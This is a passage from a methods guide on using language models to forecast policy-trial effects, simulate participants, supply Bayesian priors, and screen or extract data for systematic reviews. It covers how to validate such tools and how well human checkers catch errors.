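Another way to forecast a study's results is to have the model answer as the participants would. Ashwini Ashokkumar, a psychologist at Harvard, and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study in Nature. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments in the United States, with 469 effects and about 119,000 participants. In such experiments, groups of people read different messages and then answer questions, and the effect is the difference between the groups' answers.

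The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, the text of one message and the survey question, and asked for that person's answer. They repeated this for a representative range of people, then calculated the difference in answers between the messages as they would for real respondents. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as strongly as people's pooled forecasts did. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version with 476 effects. The correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted by GPT-4's cut-off date, so contamination is unlikely to explain it.

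But the predicted effects were too large, by a factor of about two according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who commented on the study. A correlation doesn't show this, as in the comparison of AutoSynthesis with the human team. If three messages have true effects of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 SD and the forecasts are 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, the correlation is 1, yet the MSE is the same as if every forecast had been zero, because each forecast misses by the size of the effect. Such forecasts can rank messages, but a ministry that used them to judge whether a campaign was worth its cost would estimate twice the true benefit.

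If the exaggeration is steady, a team can remove it by scaling the forecasts down, for example by half, but it needs results from similar studies to choose the factor. Vivalt's forecasts are less exaggerated. A line fitted to the forecasts and results from May onwards has a slope of 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra, where 1 would mean no systematic exaggeration. Vivalt used newer models, asked for effects directly and studied a different set of trials, so it isn't clear which of these made the difference.

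Survey experiments are also easier to predict than most policy trials. Participants read a text and answer within minutes, and a model receives the same text. The effect of farm training, by contrast, depends on whether trainers turn up, whether households attend and whether it rains. On a second collection of 15 megastudies (large experiments testing many interventions at once), Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations, though still comparable to those of pooled experts. For field trials, *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tests simulated participants on vaccination programmes in Ghana and Sweden.

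### Human forecasters

People's guesses are the fairest comparison for a model's predictions, because a ministry without a model would rely on them. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect predictions before they release their results. The platform had gathered 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast predicted the actual effects quite well.

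Overestimating an effect when planning a trial makes the trial too small, because the number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. A team that expects an effect of 0.20 SD when the true effect is 0.10 SD will recruit about a quarter of the people it needs and will probably not find a statistically significant result.

In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Bowen (2022) found across five studies that 640 professional behavioural scientists predicted experimental results no better than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect", and often worse. The no-effect rule is hard to beat when about two thirds of the available results in economics are null. The models in Vivalt's test did beat it, but on different studies, for which there were no human forecasts. Ashokkumar and colleagues compared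 people and a model on the same experiments and found them about equally accurate. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found the same in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study*, where the average forecasts of GPT-4 correlated with the results at 0.89 and those of 119 experts at 0.87.

Choosing forecasters carefully doesn't help much. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field made no difference, and more confident people were less accurate. A senior official's certainty is therefore a poor reason to prefer that official's guess. The models' errors, in contrast, were smaller when their ranges were narrower, although this compares one model's predictions across many questions, not one forecaster with another.

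Some simple corrections improve human forecasts. The Social Science Prediction Platform recommends averaging the forecasts of even a small group, moving the average towards a realistic benchmark and giving more weight to people with a good record. If five officials' forecasts average 0.20 SD and similar programmes have averaged 0.07 SD, moving halfway gives 0.135 SD. How far to move depends on how much the group has overestimated effects before, so a ministry has to keep its old forecasts and compare them with the results.

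Officials can combine the model's forecast with their own. On the survey experiments, GPT-4's predictions combined with people's were more accurate than either alone. Officials should write down their forecasts before they see the model's, since people who have seen it are likely to stay close to it and add little information of their own.

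## Using predictions and simulated participants as evidence

A ministry can treat a forecast as one more opinion, but a review team has to decide whether to count it as evidence alongside trials with real participants. Simulated participants raise the same question, and their answers are easier to mistake for evidence because they look just like trial data.

### From simulated answers to an effect

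In a simulated trial, the model generates answers for one participant at a time, based on a short profile. For the treatment group, the prompt also contains the message or offer being tested. The effect is the difference between the groups' average answers. In a direct forecast, the model outputs the effect itself.

A simulation can predict the outcome in each group accurately and still get the difference between groups wrong. Suppose 40% of a control group get vaccinated, compared with 45% of people offered a payment. A simulation that predicts 41% and 42% is within three points for both groups, but it finds an effect of one point instead of five. One that predicts 60% and 65% is 20 points too high for both groups, but it gets the effect right because the errors cancel.

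Adding simulated participants doesn't reduce the gap between the model's answers and those real people would give. With 50,000 per arm, the standard error would be about 0.006 SD, and a meta-analysis would give the simulation 250 times the weight of a trial with 200 people per arm. But that standard error only measures how much the model's answers vary.

A simulated trial can also lose the main benefit of randomisation, that the groups are alike on average even in traits nobody recorded. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that this can happen even when both groups have identical profiles, because the model infers whatever the profile leaves out from the whole prompt, including the intervention. In their example, a 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. The model may answer as a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, and as someone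 less active if the coach speaks in general terms. Any difference in satisfaction then partly reflects differences between the simulated men. Similarly, a letter offering cash for vaccination might lead the model to simulate a poorer or more hesitant person than a letter about protecting the neighbours would.

To check for this, researchers can ask the simulated people about something the intervention can't change, such as their race. If the answers differ between groups by more than chance, the model is simulating different kinds of people in each group. Lin and colleagues found such differences in several major families of models. Adding profile details relevant to both the intervention and the outcome reduced the problem. Less relevant details had inconsistent effects and sometimes made it worse.

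### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Before a trial, researchers usually judge a simulation by how closely its answers resemble those of real people. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether closer resemblance indicates more accurate estimates of treatment effects. They used an experiment on climate change in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 interventions (such as writing a letter to future generations) or none. Three small models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, simulated every participant. The outcomes, all on a scale from 0 to 100, were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and the number of trees participants earned by doing a tedious task.

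| | Average error in a person's answer | Average error in the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Two simple regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The models described individuals almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors in predicting the effects were about twice as large. However, Li and Ji fitted the regressions to 80% of the participants in each group, so the regressions drew on most of the trial's results, which nobody planning a trial would have. The comparison shows how much the simulations missed, but it doesn't mean that a regression could have forecast the effects. The effects used for scoring are also noisy, because each group had only about 80 people per country.

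Li and Ji then chose between prompts as a team would have to before a trial, by comparing simulated answers with those of 5,093 people in the control group. The most realistic prompt, which gave the model the real answers of six similar people, made the simulated effects less accurate in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the effect on tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which had the model reason through a theory of environmental values, reduced the errors in eight of the nine combinations, but the comparison with the control group would not reliably have picked it.

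Effects on behaviour were the hardest to simulate. Belief in climate change correlated only weakly with earning trees among real participants (0.11), but more strongly among GPT-4o mini's simulated participants (0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the theory-based one). When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite case, simulated beliefs generally shifted with the argument, but simulated tree planting did not. This weakness matters more for policy trials than for tests of campaign messages, because policy trials mostly measure what people do, such as whether they enrol a child in school.

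The models were small and are now old, and all the experiments were about climate change, so current models may well make smaller errors. But any model can simulate realistic answers and still produce the wrong effect, because the error in the answers and the error in the effect are different quantities.

### Two vaccination trials

In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues tested simulations of actual behaviour. They used two trials that had checked vaccinations in official records, one with 8,286 adults in Sweden and one with 3,075 people in 234 villages in Ghana. They simulated the participants with GPT-4o and four openly available models, and scored the results on 60% of each trial's participants.

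Among those participants, a Swedish offer of 200 kronor (about $24) raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. The four open models, after training on 87,680 records from other vaccination studies, predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. They could not have learned from those records that cash works, because the records included only two cash incentives with a measured behaviour. One had raised uptake by a single point, and a labelling error made the other appear to lower it by 14 points. GPT-4o, without extra training, predicted 4.2 points, which matches the trial's published estimate, but its training data may have included the paper.

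The researchers also trained the open models on pilot data from a random fifth of each trial's participants (in Ghana, a random fifth of the villages). The simulated vaccination rates became realistic, but the simulated effects copied those in the pilot, including its chance errors. In the Swedish pilot, the payment had raised vaccination by only 1.6 points, and the models put the effect between 1.6 and 2.8. In the Ghana pilot, the larger cash incentive appeared to lower vaccination by 6.9 points, though it raised vaccination by 11.2 points among the people used for scoring. The models there had mostly learned which of the pilot's villages had high vaccination rates, which was little help in predicting other villages.

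Forecasting no effect for every intervention did about as well as the pilot-trained models. Its typical error was 2.3 points in Sweden, compared with 2.3 to 3.0 for the models, and 10.2 points in Ghana, compared with 6.1 to 13.3. Even a perfect forecaster might not have done noticeably better, because sampling noise alone could produce errors of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana.

### Why direct forecasts did better

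These results are much worse than those of Vivalt, whose models clearly beat a forecast of zero, and of Ashokkumar and colleagues, whose simulated survey respondents ranked messages well.

One difference is that Vivalt asked the models for the effect itself, so they could use what they had learned about similar programmes, including how small most effects are. In a simulation, each answer concerns one person, and nothing keeps the difference between the two group averages to a plausible size.

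Vivalt's models were also far more capable. Capability can't be the whole explanation, because Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4, which is older than every model in the two simulation studies, though probably larger than most of them. Ashokkumar and colleagues predicted immediate survey answers, which are easier to predict than behaviour, and they emphasised correlations, which don't penalise predictions for exaggerating effects. The two simulation studies scored predictions of the size of each effect, and the arms of a single trial may differ by only a point or two.

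Neither Vivalt nor the two simulation studies had one model both forecast and simulate the same trials, so it is unclear how much each difference matters. For now, the evidence is better for asking a model directly to estimate the effect of a programme meant to change behaviour than for simulating the participants.

### Correcting predictions with real data

Even biased predictions can make an estimate more precise if researchers have enough real data to correct them. This method is called prediction-powered inference, and *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use it with simulated participants. For example, a ministry estimating the share of children enrolled in school could use the method if it can afford to survey 500 households and has a register describing 5,000 others.

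1. The model predicts enrolment for all 5,500 households. The average prediction for the 5,000 households outside the survey is 70%.
2. For the 500 surveyed households, the average prediction is 72%, but the survey finds 61%. The predictions are therefore 11 points too high.
3. The ministry subtracts this error from the first average, which gives 70 − 11 = 59%.

The corrected estimate is 59%, not the survey's 61%, because the model predicted slightly higher enrolment among the surveyed households (72%) than among the others (70%). If the model had overstated enrolment by 30 points everywhere, the correction would have removed 30 points, so the estimate is valid even if the predictions are poor.

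Poor predictions do cost precision. Most of the uncertainty comes from measuring the model's error on only 500 households, and the more the error varies from household to household, the less exact that measurement is. The survey alone has a standard error of 2.2 points. Predictions that vary as much as enrolment does but are unrelated to it would raise this to 3.2. To prevent that, newer versions of the method add a weight, λ:

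estimate = survey average − λ × (average prediction for surveyed households − average prediction for the others)

With λ = 1, this is the calculation above, and with λ = 0 it is the survey average. The software chooses the λ that minimises the uncertainty, so useless predictions get a weight near zero. The choice isn't perfect in a small sample. Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* that prediction-powered methods can still lose precision when the predictions are poor. They propose a method with separate weights for each treatment arm and type of participant.

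To estimate a programme's effect this way, researchers need real outcomes from both the treatment group and the control group, so the method can make a trial's estimate more precise but can't replace the trial. The additional people must also resemble the real participants, or researchers must reweight them, and the model must not have been trained on the trial's data.

The gains so far are modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas that added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 real ones and reached the precision of at most 11,275 real ones. In the Swedish vaccination trial, the best predictions were worth 15% more participants, or about 250 people on top of 1,657. The gain depended on the correlation ρ between predictions and outcomes, after allowing for what the trial's own analysis already used:

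effective sample = real sample / (1 − 0.75 × ρ²)

The 0.75 reflects that trial's ratio of people with only predictions to people with real outcomes. A correlation of 0.36 increases the effective sample size by 11%, and one of 0.10 increases it by less than 1%. A simple regression on participants' existing answers to four questions about vaccination gained 9% to 15%. When Batistoni and colleagues replaced each predicted probability with a yes or no, as a simulated participant would answer, the pilot-trained models' average gain fell from 10% to 2%.

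In Ghana, the model produced no gain distinguishable from zero. Measuring the same number of people across 134 villages instead of 45 would have cut the standard error by 31% to 41%, so a better sampling plan would have helped far more than the model did.

Predictions from a language model may improve precision more when they draw on text that an ordinary regression can't use. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) uses a model's predictions as an additional control variable, which leaves the estimated effect unbiased even if the predictions are bad. In a trial of whether free access to scientific papers increases citations, GPT-4o mini made predictions from the papers' abstracts, and in one setting this improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more papers. Open-ended survey answers might improve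 precision in a policy trial in the same way.

Reviewers can include a trial analysed in either of these ways like any other, using its reported effect and standard error. They should record only the number of real participants. If an extraction tool counted 110,000 people instead of the 10,000 real ones, and the code converted a t-statistic to Hedges' g, the effect would come out at about a third of the correct size.

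### A forecast as a prior

A prior is what someone believes about an effect before seeing a new result. A Bayesian calculation combines the prior with the result and weights each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. Suppose a model forecasts an effect of 0.05 SD, and a trial with 200 people per arm then finds 0.20 SD with a standard error of 0.10. A team could set the forecast's variance to 0.0145, the average squared error of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts after Vivalt removed the trials' own sampling noise.

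| | Effect | Variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.05 | 0.0145 | 69 |
| Trial | 0.20 | 0.0100 | 100 |

combined effect = (69 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.20) / (69 + 100) = 0.14

The standard error is 1 / √169, or 0.077, so the 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.29. The trial's own interval ran from just above zero to 0.40. Adding the forecast reduced the estimate by almost a third, and the interval now includes zero.

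In this calculation, the forecast counts as much as a trial with about 140 people per arm. That weight is reasonable only if the average error across Vivalt's papers applies to this programme. If forecasts for this kind of programme typically missed by 0.20 SD, the forecast's weight would fall to 25 and the combined effect would be 0.17.

Running the model many times doesn't justify giving its forecasts more weight. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, had two models supply priors for regressions on small datasets, such as housing data. The errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated runs, reworded prompts and models from different companies, and an average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. In the example above, a team that collected 20 forecasts of 0.05 and treated them as independent would divide the variance by 20. The combined effect would be 0.06,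 with an interval from 0.01 to 0.11. This would overstate the evidence for a small effect, because the team has only one trial, which found 0.20, and what amounts to one forecast.

A model's stated uncertainty is also a poor basis for weighting its predictions. In Zou and Liu's tests, the share of true values inside the stated ranges varied from 10% to 100%. The newer models in Vivalt's study gave ranges that were about right. But *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) tested models on 7,207 registered medical trials, and their 90% intervals contained the actual result only 58% to 70% of the time. The measured errors of past forecasts on similar studies are a safer basis.

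The evidence on whether such priors help is mixed. Zou and Liu's models improved the estimates on six of 18 further problems and made them worse on four. Mixing the model's prior with a vaguer one was safer, because the mixture relies more on the vague prior when the data contradict the model. In medicine, *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025) reports that an analysis of side effects using model-supplied priors and 80% of the data did at least as well as a conventional meta-analysis using all of it.

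### Counting the same studies twice

A prior should contain only information from outside the data it is combined with. A model's forecast for an unfinished trial can meet this condition. In a review, the data are the earlier studies, and the model may recall their results. Some of Vivalt's models did this with papers whose findings were already public.

Suppose a review finds two trials of a programme, each with a standard error of 0.10. A published trial found an effect of 0.18 SD and an unpublished ministry evaluation found 0.06. The pooled effect is 0.12, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.26. A model with access to only the published trial forecasts 0.18. If the team adds this forecast with a variance of 0.0145, the pooled effect rises to 0.14 and the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.25. The programme now appears to work, although nobody has collected new data. The published result now gets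 63% of the weight instead of half because the forecast repeats it.

Finding the ministry's report was meant to reduce publication bias, but adding the forecast also undoes this. A model trained mostly on published research will tend to forecast what that research found, so its forecast moves the average back towards the published results.

A team could avoid direct double counting by using a model whose training data ended before the first study in the review appeared, but many reviews include studies that are older than language models. Asking the model to ignore the included studies isn't reliable, because nobody can confirm that it has done so.

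### Whether a review should count predictions

The case for counting forecasts as evidence is strongest when there is one trial or none. Readers will interpret a single trial in the light of their own expectations anyway, and a forecast with a known record of errors is easier to examine than an official's hunch. A forecast may also draw on related programmes that the review's criteria excluded.

However, a forecast contains no observations of the programme, so reviewers can't appraise how researchers assigned people to groups or how many dropped out. Hullman and colleagues set out two conditions for using simulated answers in place of real ones. The relevant studies must not be in the model's training data, and the model's errors must not be related to the variables under study. The first condition is hard to check because companies rarely release the training data of their largest models.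 The second matters even for accurate models. In one simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, predictions that were 90% accurate biased a regression estimate by about 30%, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Researchers who could show that the second condition held would already know enough about people's answers not to need simulated ones.

Simulated participants can also produce false positives. Hullman and colleagues describe an attempt to reproduce 156 psychology and management experiments with simulated participants. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among real people. A model with both of these rates would give significant results about as often for programmes that don't work as for programmes that do, so its significant results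 would be no evidence that a programme works.

A ministry has to make decisions even when no trials exist, so it may reasonably consult a forecast. This works best if the review pools only data from real participants and reports any forecast on a separate line. Readers can then decide how much weight to give the forecast, if any. Most readers can't remove a forecast that is included in the published average.

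### Priorities, planning and surprising results

Forecasts and simulations can still help a team decide what to study or check, because an error at that stage wastes effort but does not enter the pooled estimate. Vivalt suggests concentrating research on questions where the forecast has a wide range and the answer could change a decision. A review team can use the same rule to choose which evidence gaps to highlight.

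Researchers with twenty versions of a message can simulate responses to all of them and test the most promising few with people, though the ranking will be rough. In four simulated experiments that Hullman and colleagues cite, the model got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and both failures were among the smaller effects. Effects in policy trials are often small, so the model is likely to make more mistakes there. Li and Ji recommend using simulated effects only for screening unless researchers have checked them against real effects, ideally from experiments with similar interventions and outcomes.

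Before a trial's fieldwork starts, a team can use simulated data to find confusing questions and test its analysis code. Using predictions to justify a smaller control group is much riskier, and *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* argues against it even for medical trials, where far more past results are available.

Forecasts can also flag results that need a second look. If a model forecasts an effect between −0.10 and 0.20 SD and the extraction table has 1.41, someone should reread the paper, and may find that the tool mistook a standard error for a standard deviation. But checking only the surprising results would bias the review towards the forecasts. If the tool reversed a sign and recorded a harmful effect of −0.15 as 0.15, nobody would check it, because 0.15 is within the forecast range. The team therefore also needs to check a random sample of the unsurprising results.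 If a surprising result matches the paper, it should keep its full weight.

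## Testing a tool for a particular review

Published scores are a poor guide to how a tool will perform on a new review because results vary widely between reviews. A team can instead validate the tool by measuring its performance on a sample of the team's own records or papers before relying on it. In verification, a person checks the tool's actual outputs against the sources and corrects any errors in the outputs.

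### When verification is enough

Verification is enough if a person will read every output and can judge it from the output and its source. A draft protocol and a search query translated for another database both meet these conditions. A team needs validation if it will rely on outputs that nobody reads, such as the thousands of records that a first filter rejects.

RAISE, guidance by researchers from several review organisations, divides the tasks in much the same way. In *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair give question formulation, drafting and query translation as examples of tasks that need human verification, and screening, data extraction and quality assessment as examples of tasks that need validation. Under the RAISE definition of verification, which Cochrane reproduces, a person typically reads the whole output and amends it where necessary.

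Extraction needs validation even though a person often checks every entry. The checker sees only what the tool extracted and can easily miss what it left out, as happened in Gartlehner and colleagues' health reviews.

For a small review, though, a formal test may take more work than it saves. Forty studies with ten items each make 400 entries, so a test on 300 of them would mean extracting three quarters of the data by hand. The team might as well have people check all 400 entries and extract a few papers from scratch to look for omissions. With 2,000 studies and the same ten items, 300 entries would be 1.5% of the data.

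### The steps of a validation

1. Write down what the tool will do and the worst mistake it could make. For a model that filters records in a review of cash transfers, the worst mistake is rejecting an eligible trial. In extraction, it might be recording an effect for the wrong treatment arm. A tool that does both jobs needs two tests.
2. Build a reference standard from the review's own material. Draw records or papers at random, then have two people answer independently and settle their differences before either sees the tool's output.
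3. Keep the sample for writing prompts apart from the sample for testing. Each revision fits the prompt more closely to the papers at hand, so its score on those papers will be too high. Remove duplicates first, because a record that is in both samples gives away its answer. The Evidence Synthesis Hackathon offers a free tool, RefRandomiser, that splits a file of search results at random.
4. Fix the model version, the prompt, the settings and the software that converts the PDFs. If the supplier withdraws the model during the review, test its replacement on the same sample.
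5. Run the tool more than once, and score the procedure the review will actually use. If the team plans to take the majority answer of five runs, it should test the majority answer.
6. Score each type of item separately. An average over publication years and standard errors hides the errors that affect the pooled estimate.
7. Apply a rule written before the test. For example, the team could use the model as a first filter if it passes, and only as a second reader if it fails.
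8. Check samples of the output again during the review.

Researchers who extract data professionally follow much the same steps when they test a model. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a protocol for testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 110 child health trials. The team will write its prompts using ten of the trials, then test the model on the other 100 without changing the prompts. It will also repeat 25 of the extractions after a week and again after a month to see whether the answers change.

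Ten papers may be too few to write a good prompt for multi-arm trials, but a team trying to save labour can't extract many more by hand. *Aims and introduction*, from DESTINY, a project on evidence tools for climate and health, suggests working in small batches. The team revises its prompts on one batch until the results stop improving, then tests them on a new batch. If the score is too low, the team adds the new batch to the papers it uses for writing prompts and draws another. Once a batch gives a satisfactory score, the team runs a final test on papers it has never used. DEET, DESTINY's open-source toolkit for this process, can import data from common review programs, as Metzendorf and Callaghan (2026) showed in a webinar.

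A simple way to measure consistency across repeat runs is to calculate the share that gave the most common answer. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* used this measure over ten consecutive extractions in a test on a public health review with several study designs. If seven runs return 0.31 and three return 0.13, the score is 70%, whichever value is correct.

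Scoring an extracted effect as right or wrong also treats a harmless error, such as recording 0.30 SD instead of 0.31, the same as a serious one, such as recording 1.41 instead of 0.10. The child health protocol grades errors by whether they would lead to a wrong conclusion. It also counts linked errors once, so if the model picks the wrong primary outcome and therefore gets the effect and follow-up date wrong too, that is one mistake. *How we evaluate AI models for evidence synthesis*, from the company behind the widely used review program Covidence, recommends choosing the measure by the mistake to avoid. For screening, that measure is usually sensitivity. For a single value such as a sample size, it is often precision, since people may accept a plausible wrong number without question.

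### How many records and papers to check

Suppose a team wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a screening tool's sensitivity is at least 95%. A tool with a sensitivity of exactly 95% finds all of n relevant records with probability 0.95ⁿ. This probability first falls below 5% at n = 59, so finding 59 out of 59 relevant records is enough. If only 2% of the records are relevant, people have to screen about 59 / 0.02 = 2,950 random records to find 59 relevant ones.

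However, if the rule allows no misses, a tool with a true sensitivity of 98% would pass only 30% of the time. Allowing a few misses in a larger sample protects equally well against bad tools and rejects fewer good ones.

| Misses allowed | Relevant records needed | Random records to screen at 2% prevalence | Chance that a tool with 98% sensitivity passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 2,950 | 30% |
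| 1 | 93 | 4,650 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 6,200 | 55% |
| 6 | 234 | 11,700 | 81% |

The team has to choose a row before the test. If it starts with 59 records, finds a miss, and moves on to 93, a poor tool gets a second chance to pass and the 95% confidence no longer holds.

The number of records needed for validation doesn't depend on the size of the search, so validation adds proportionally more work to a small review. For 3ie's 221,000 records on agriculture, 2,950 is 1.3% of the total. In a review with 10,000 records, of which 200 are relevant, it is nearly a third, and the last row of the table would need more records than the search returned. If people screen 2,950 of those 10,000 records and the model filters the rest with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, people will read about 3,775. Without the test, they would read 1,170. The test cuts the saving from 88% of the reading to 62%, not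 counting the second person's reading of the sample.

A team that can't do this can accept less certainty. DESTINY notes that a review may not need 95% confidence, and that a 50% interval shrinks much faster as the sample grows. By its method, a tool must find 36 out of 36 items for a two-sided 95% interval to exclude a sensitivity of 90%, but only 14 out of 14 for a 50% interval. However, a tool with a sensitivity of exactly 90% would find all 14 about 23% of the time. That may be acceptable for a rapid review or a second reader, but it is a large risk if the model is a first filter for a meta-analysis.

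For extraction, the corresponding rule of thumb is that if a sample of n items contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. With no errors in 300 items, the rate is probably below 1%. With three errors in 300, it is probably below 2.6%.

These limits assume that errors are unrelated, but errors cluster in difficult papers. The design effect used for clustered trials gives a rough correction. If the correlation between errors in the same paper is 0.10, then 300 items from ten papers are equivalent to about 77 independent items, since 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.10) ≈ 77. An error-free sample then shows only that the error rate is below 3.8%. The same number of items from 100 papers is equivalent to 250 independent items, which lowers the limit to 1.2%. The 0.10 is an assumption that a sample without errors can't test. It is therefore better to take three items from each of many papers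 than thirty from each of a few, as long as the papers include enough of the items that matter.

After its team removes the linked items, the child health test will have 4,400 items, 44 from each of 100 trials. With a correlation of 0.10 between items from the same trial, they would give about as much information as 830 independent items.

### When the reference standard misleads

A test that treats people's answers as correct also treats their mistakes as correct, which can make a tool look worse than it is. If screeners wrongly mark one irrelevant record as relevant, a perfect tool will exclude it and fail a test that allows no misses. In the otto-SR study, Cao and colleagues reported that the system found a median of two eligible studies per Cochrane review that the original review teams had probably overlooked. A test against the published lists of included studies would have counted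 these as false alarms.

Human errors can also make a tool look better than it is. Suppose a search returns 200 relevant records and people find 180 of them. The tool finds 171 of the 180, which gives a measured sensitivity of 95%. The other 20 have vague abstracts, and the tool finds only five of them. Its true sensitivity is 176 / 200, or 88%, but the test can't show this because it counts only the relevant records that people found.

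Teams usually deal with human error by having a senior person reread the disagreements. That person should not know which answer came from the tool. Rereading only the disagreements still favours the tool, because an answer that both the people and the tool got wrong counts as correct. The child health protocol has this weakness, because its adjudicator won't assess items on which the two methods agree. If both methods recorded a standard error as a standard deviation, nobody would notice. Rereading a random sample of the agreed items would show how common such errors are.

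Using a published review as the answer key saves a team from doing the extraction itself, but the review, including its table of effect sizes, may be in the model's training data. This contamination does less harm than in forecasting because the model is also given the paper. It can still hide a failure to find the right column, because the model may reproduce the published value without using the table. A team can avoid this by testing on papers released after the model's cut-off date or on its own unpublished coding. It can also change some numbers in a copy of the paper. If the model still returns the original 0.31 after the table has been changed to 0.47, it didn't get the answer from the table.

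Test samples also tend to contain too many easy papers. The child health test uses only open-access trials and leaves out pilot studies. In a policy review, the easy papers are journal articles in English that convert cleanly to text, and the hard ones are ministry reports and trials with many arms. Random sampling helps, but if a tenth of the studies are ministry reports, a random sample of 20 papers will contain none of them 12% of the time. The team can instead sample each type separately and weight the results by each type's share of the review. If the error rate is 1% for journal articles and 8% for ministry reports, the weighted rate is 1.7%. In that case, it is better to use the model only for the articles and extract data from the reports by hand, because most of the model's errors per paper are in the reports.

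### Whether people catch wrong numbers

A person usually checks the tool's output before it enters a review, so the checking needs testing too. Experiments suggest that people accept many wrong answers that a computer suggests.

The most relevant experiment is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Participants who had to enter the right figure whenever they flagged one as wrong made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants' attitudes to AI, surveyed a week earlier, were the best predictor of performance, and sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts. A review team could therefore let checkers flag an entry with one click and have somebody else correct it, and it shouldn't leave the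 checking to the colleague who championed the tool.

The evidence shown beside an answer also affects how well people check it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check answers about three popular articles on wildlife conservation, after replacing about 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer. Both the paragraphs and the explanations saved time. People with the paragraphs were about as accurate as people with the full text, but people with the explanations caught fewer of the errors. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so an explanation that weighs the evidence might do less harm. They found preliminary signs that over-reliance was worse for complex answers, and they recommend showing the full document for those.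 An effect from a regression table is surely a complex answer, because its meaning depends on column headings and notes.

Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% when the suggestion was right to 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced ones, it fell from 80% to 20%.

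None of these people were reviewers comparing an entry with its source under a protocol, and rating a mammogram takes far more judgement than copying a coefficient. In real health reviews, data that Claude extracted and a human checked had about as many major errors as data extracted entirely by humans. That is reassuring about the combination, but it doesn't show how many of Claude's errors the checkers caught, because Claude may have made few. The planted errors in two of the experiments were also frequent, at about 30%, and checkers may be less alert when only one entry in fifty is wrong.

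One way to avoid the problem is for people to extract the data before the model sees the papers. For *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), a dataset of published comparisons between methods, people extracted everything, then GPT-4 searched each paper for the same comparisons and checked the numbers, and a person settled any disagreements. This saves no extraction time, so it suits the few items behind the pooled estimate better than a whole coding sheet. Having two people check the same AI draft is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that agreement between people who saw the same suggestion overstates quality.

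A model's check cannot replace a person's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed nearly all the errors that Stewart-Evans and colleagues planted in an extraction table, and it cited page numbers for some of the wrong entries. A page number in a checking report is therefore not evidence that the entry is right.

### Checks during the review

A team can estimate how many errors its checkers miss by planting some. Suppose it puts 20 wrong entries into the extraction table and keeps a list of them, and the checkers catch 16 of these along with 12 real errors. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the checkers catch about 80% of both, so there were about 15 real errors and about three remain. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The planted errors should be the kinds that matter, such as an effect moved to the neighbouring arm, and the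 team must remove them all afterwards.

To check for omissions, which planted errors don't test, someone has to extract data from a few randomly chosen papers without seeing the tool's output, then compare the results with the tool's.

During screening, reading a sample of the records the model rejected can show whether it has started to reject relevant ones. But finding no mistakes in such a sample, as happened in RAND's opioid review, proves little, so this check can't replace the test at the start.

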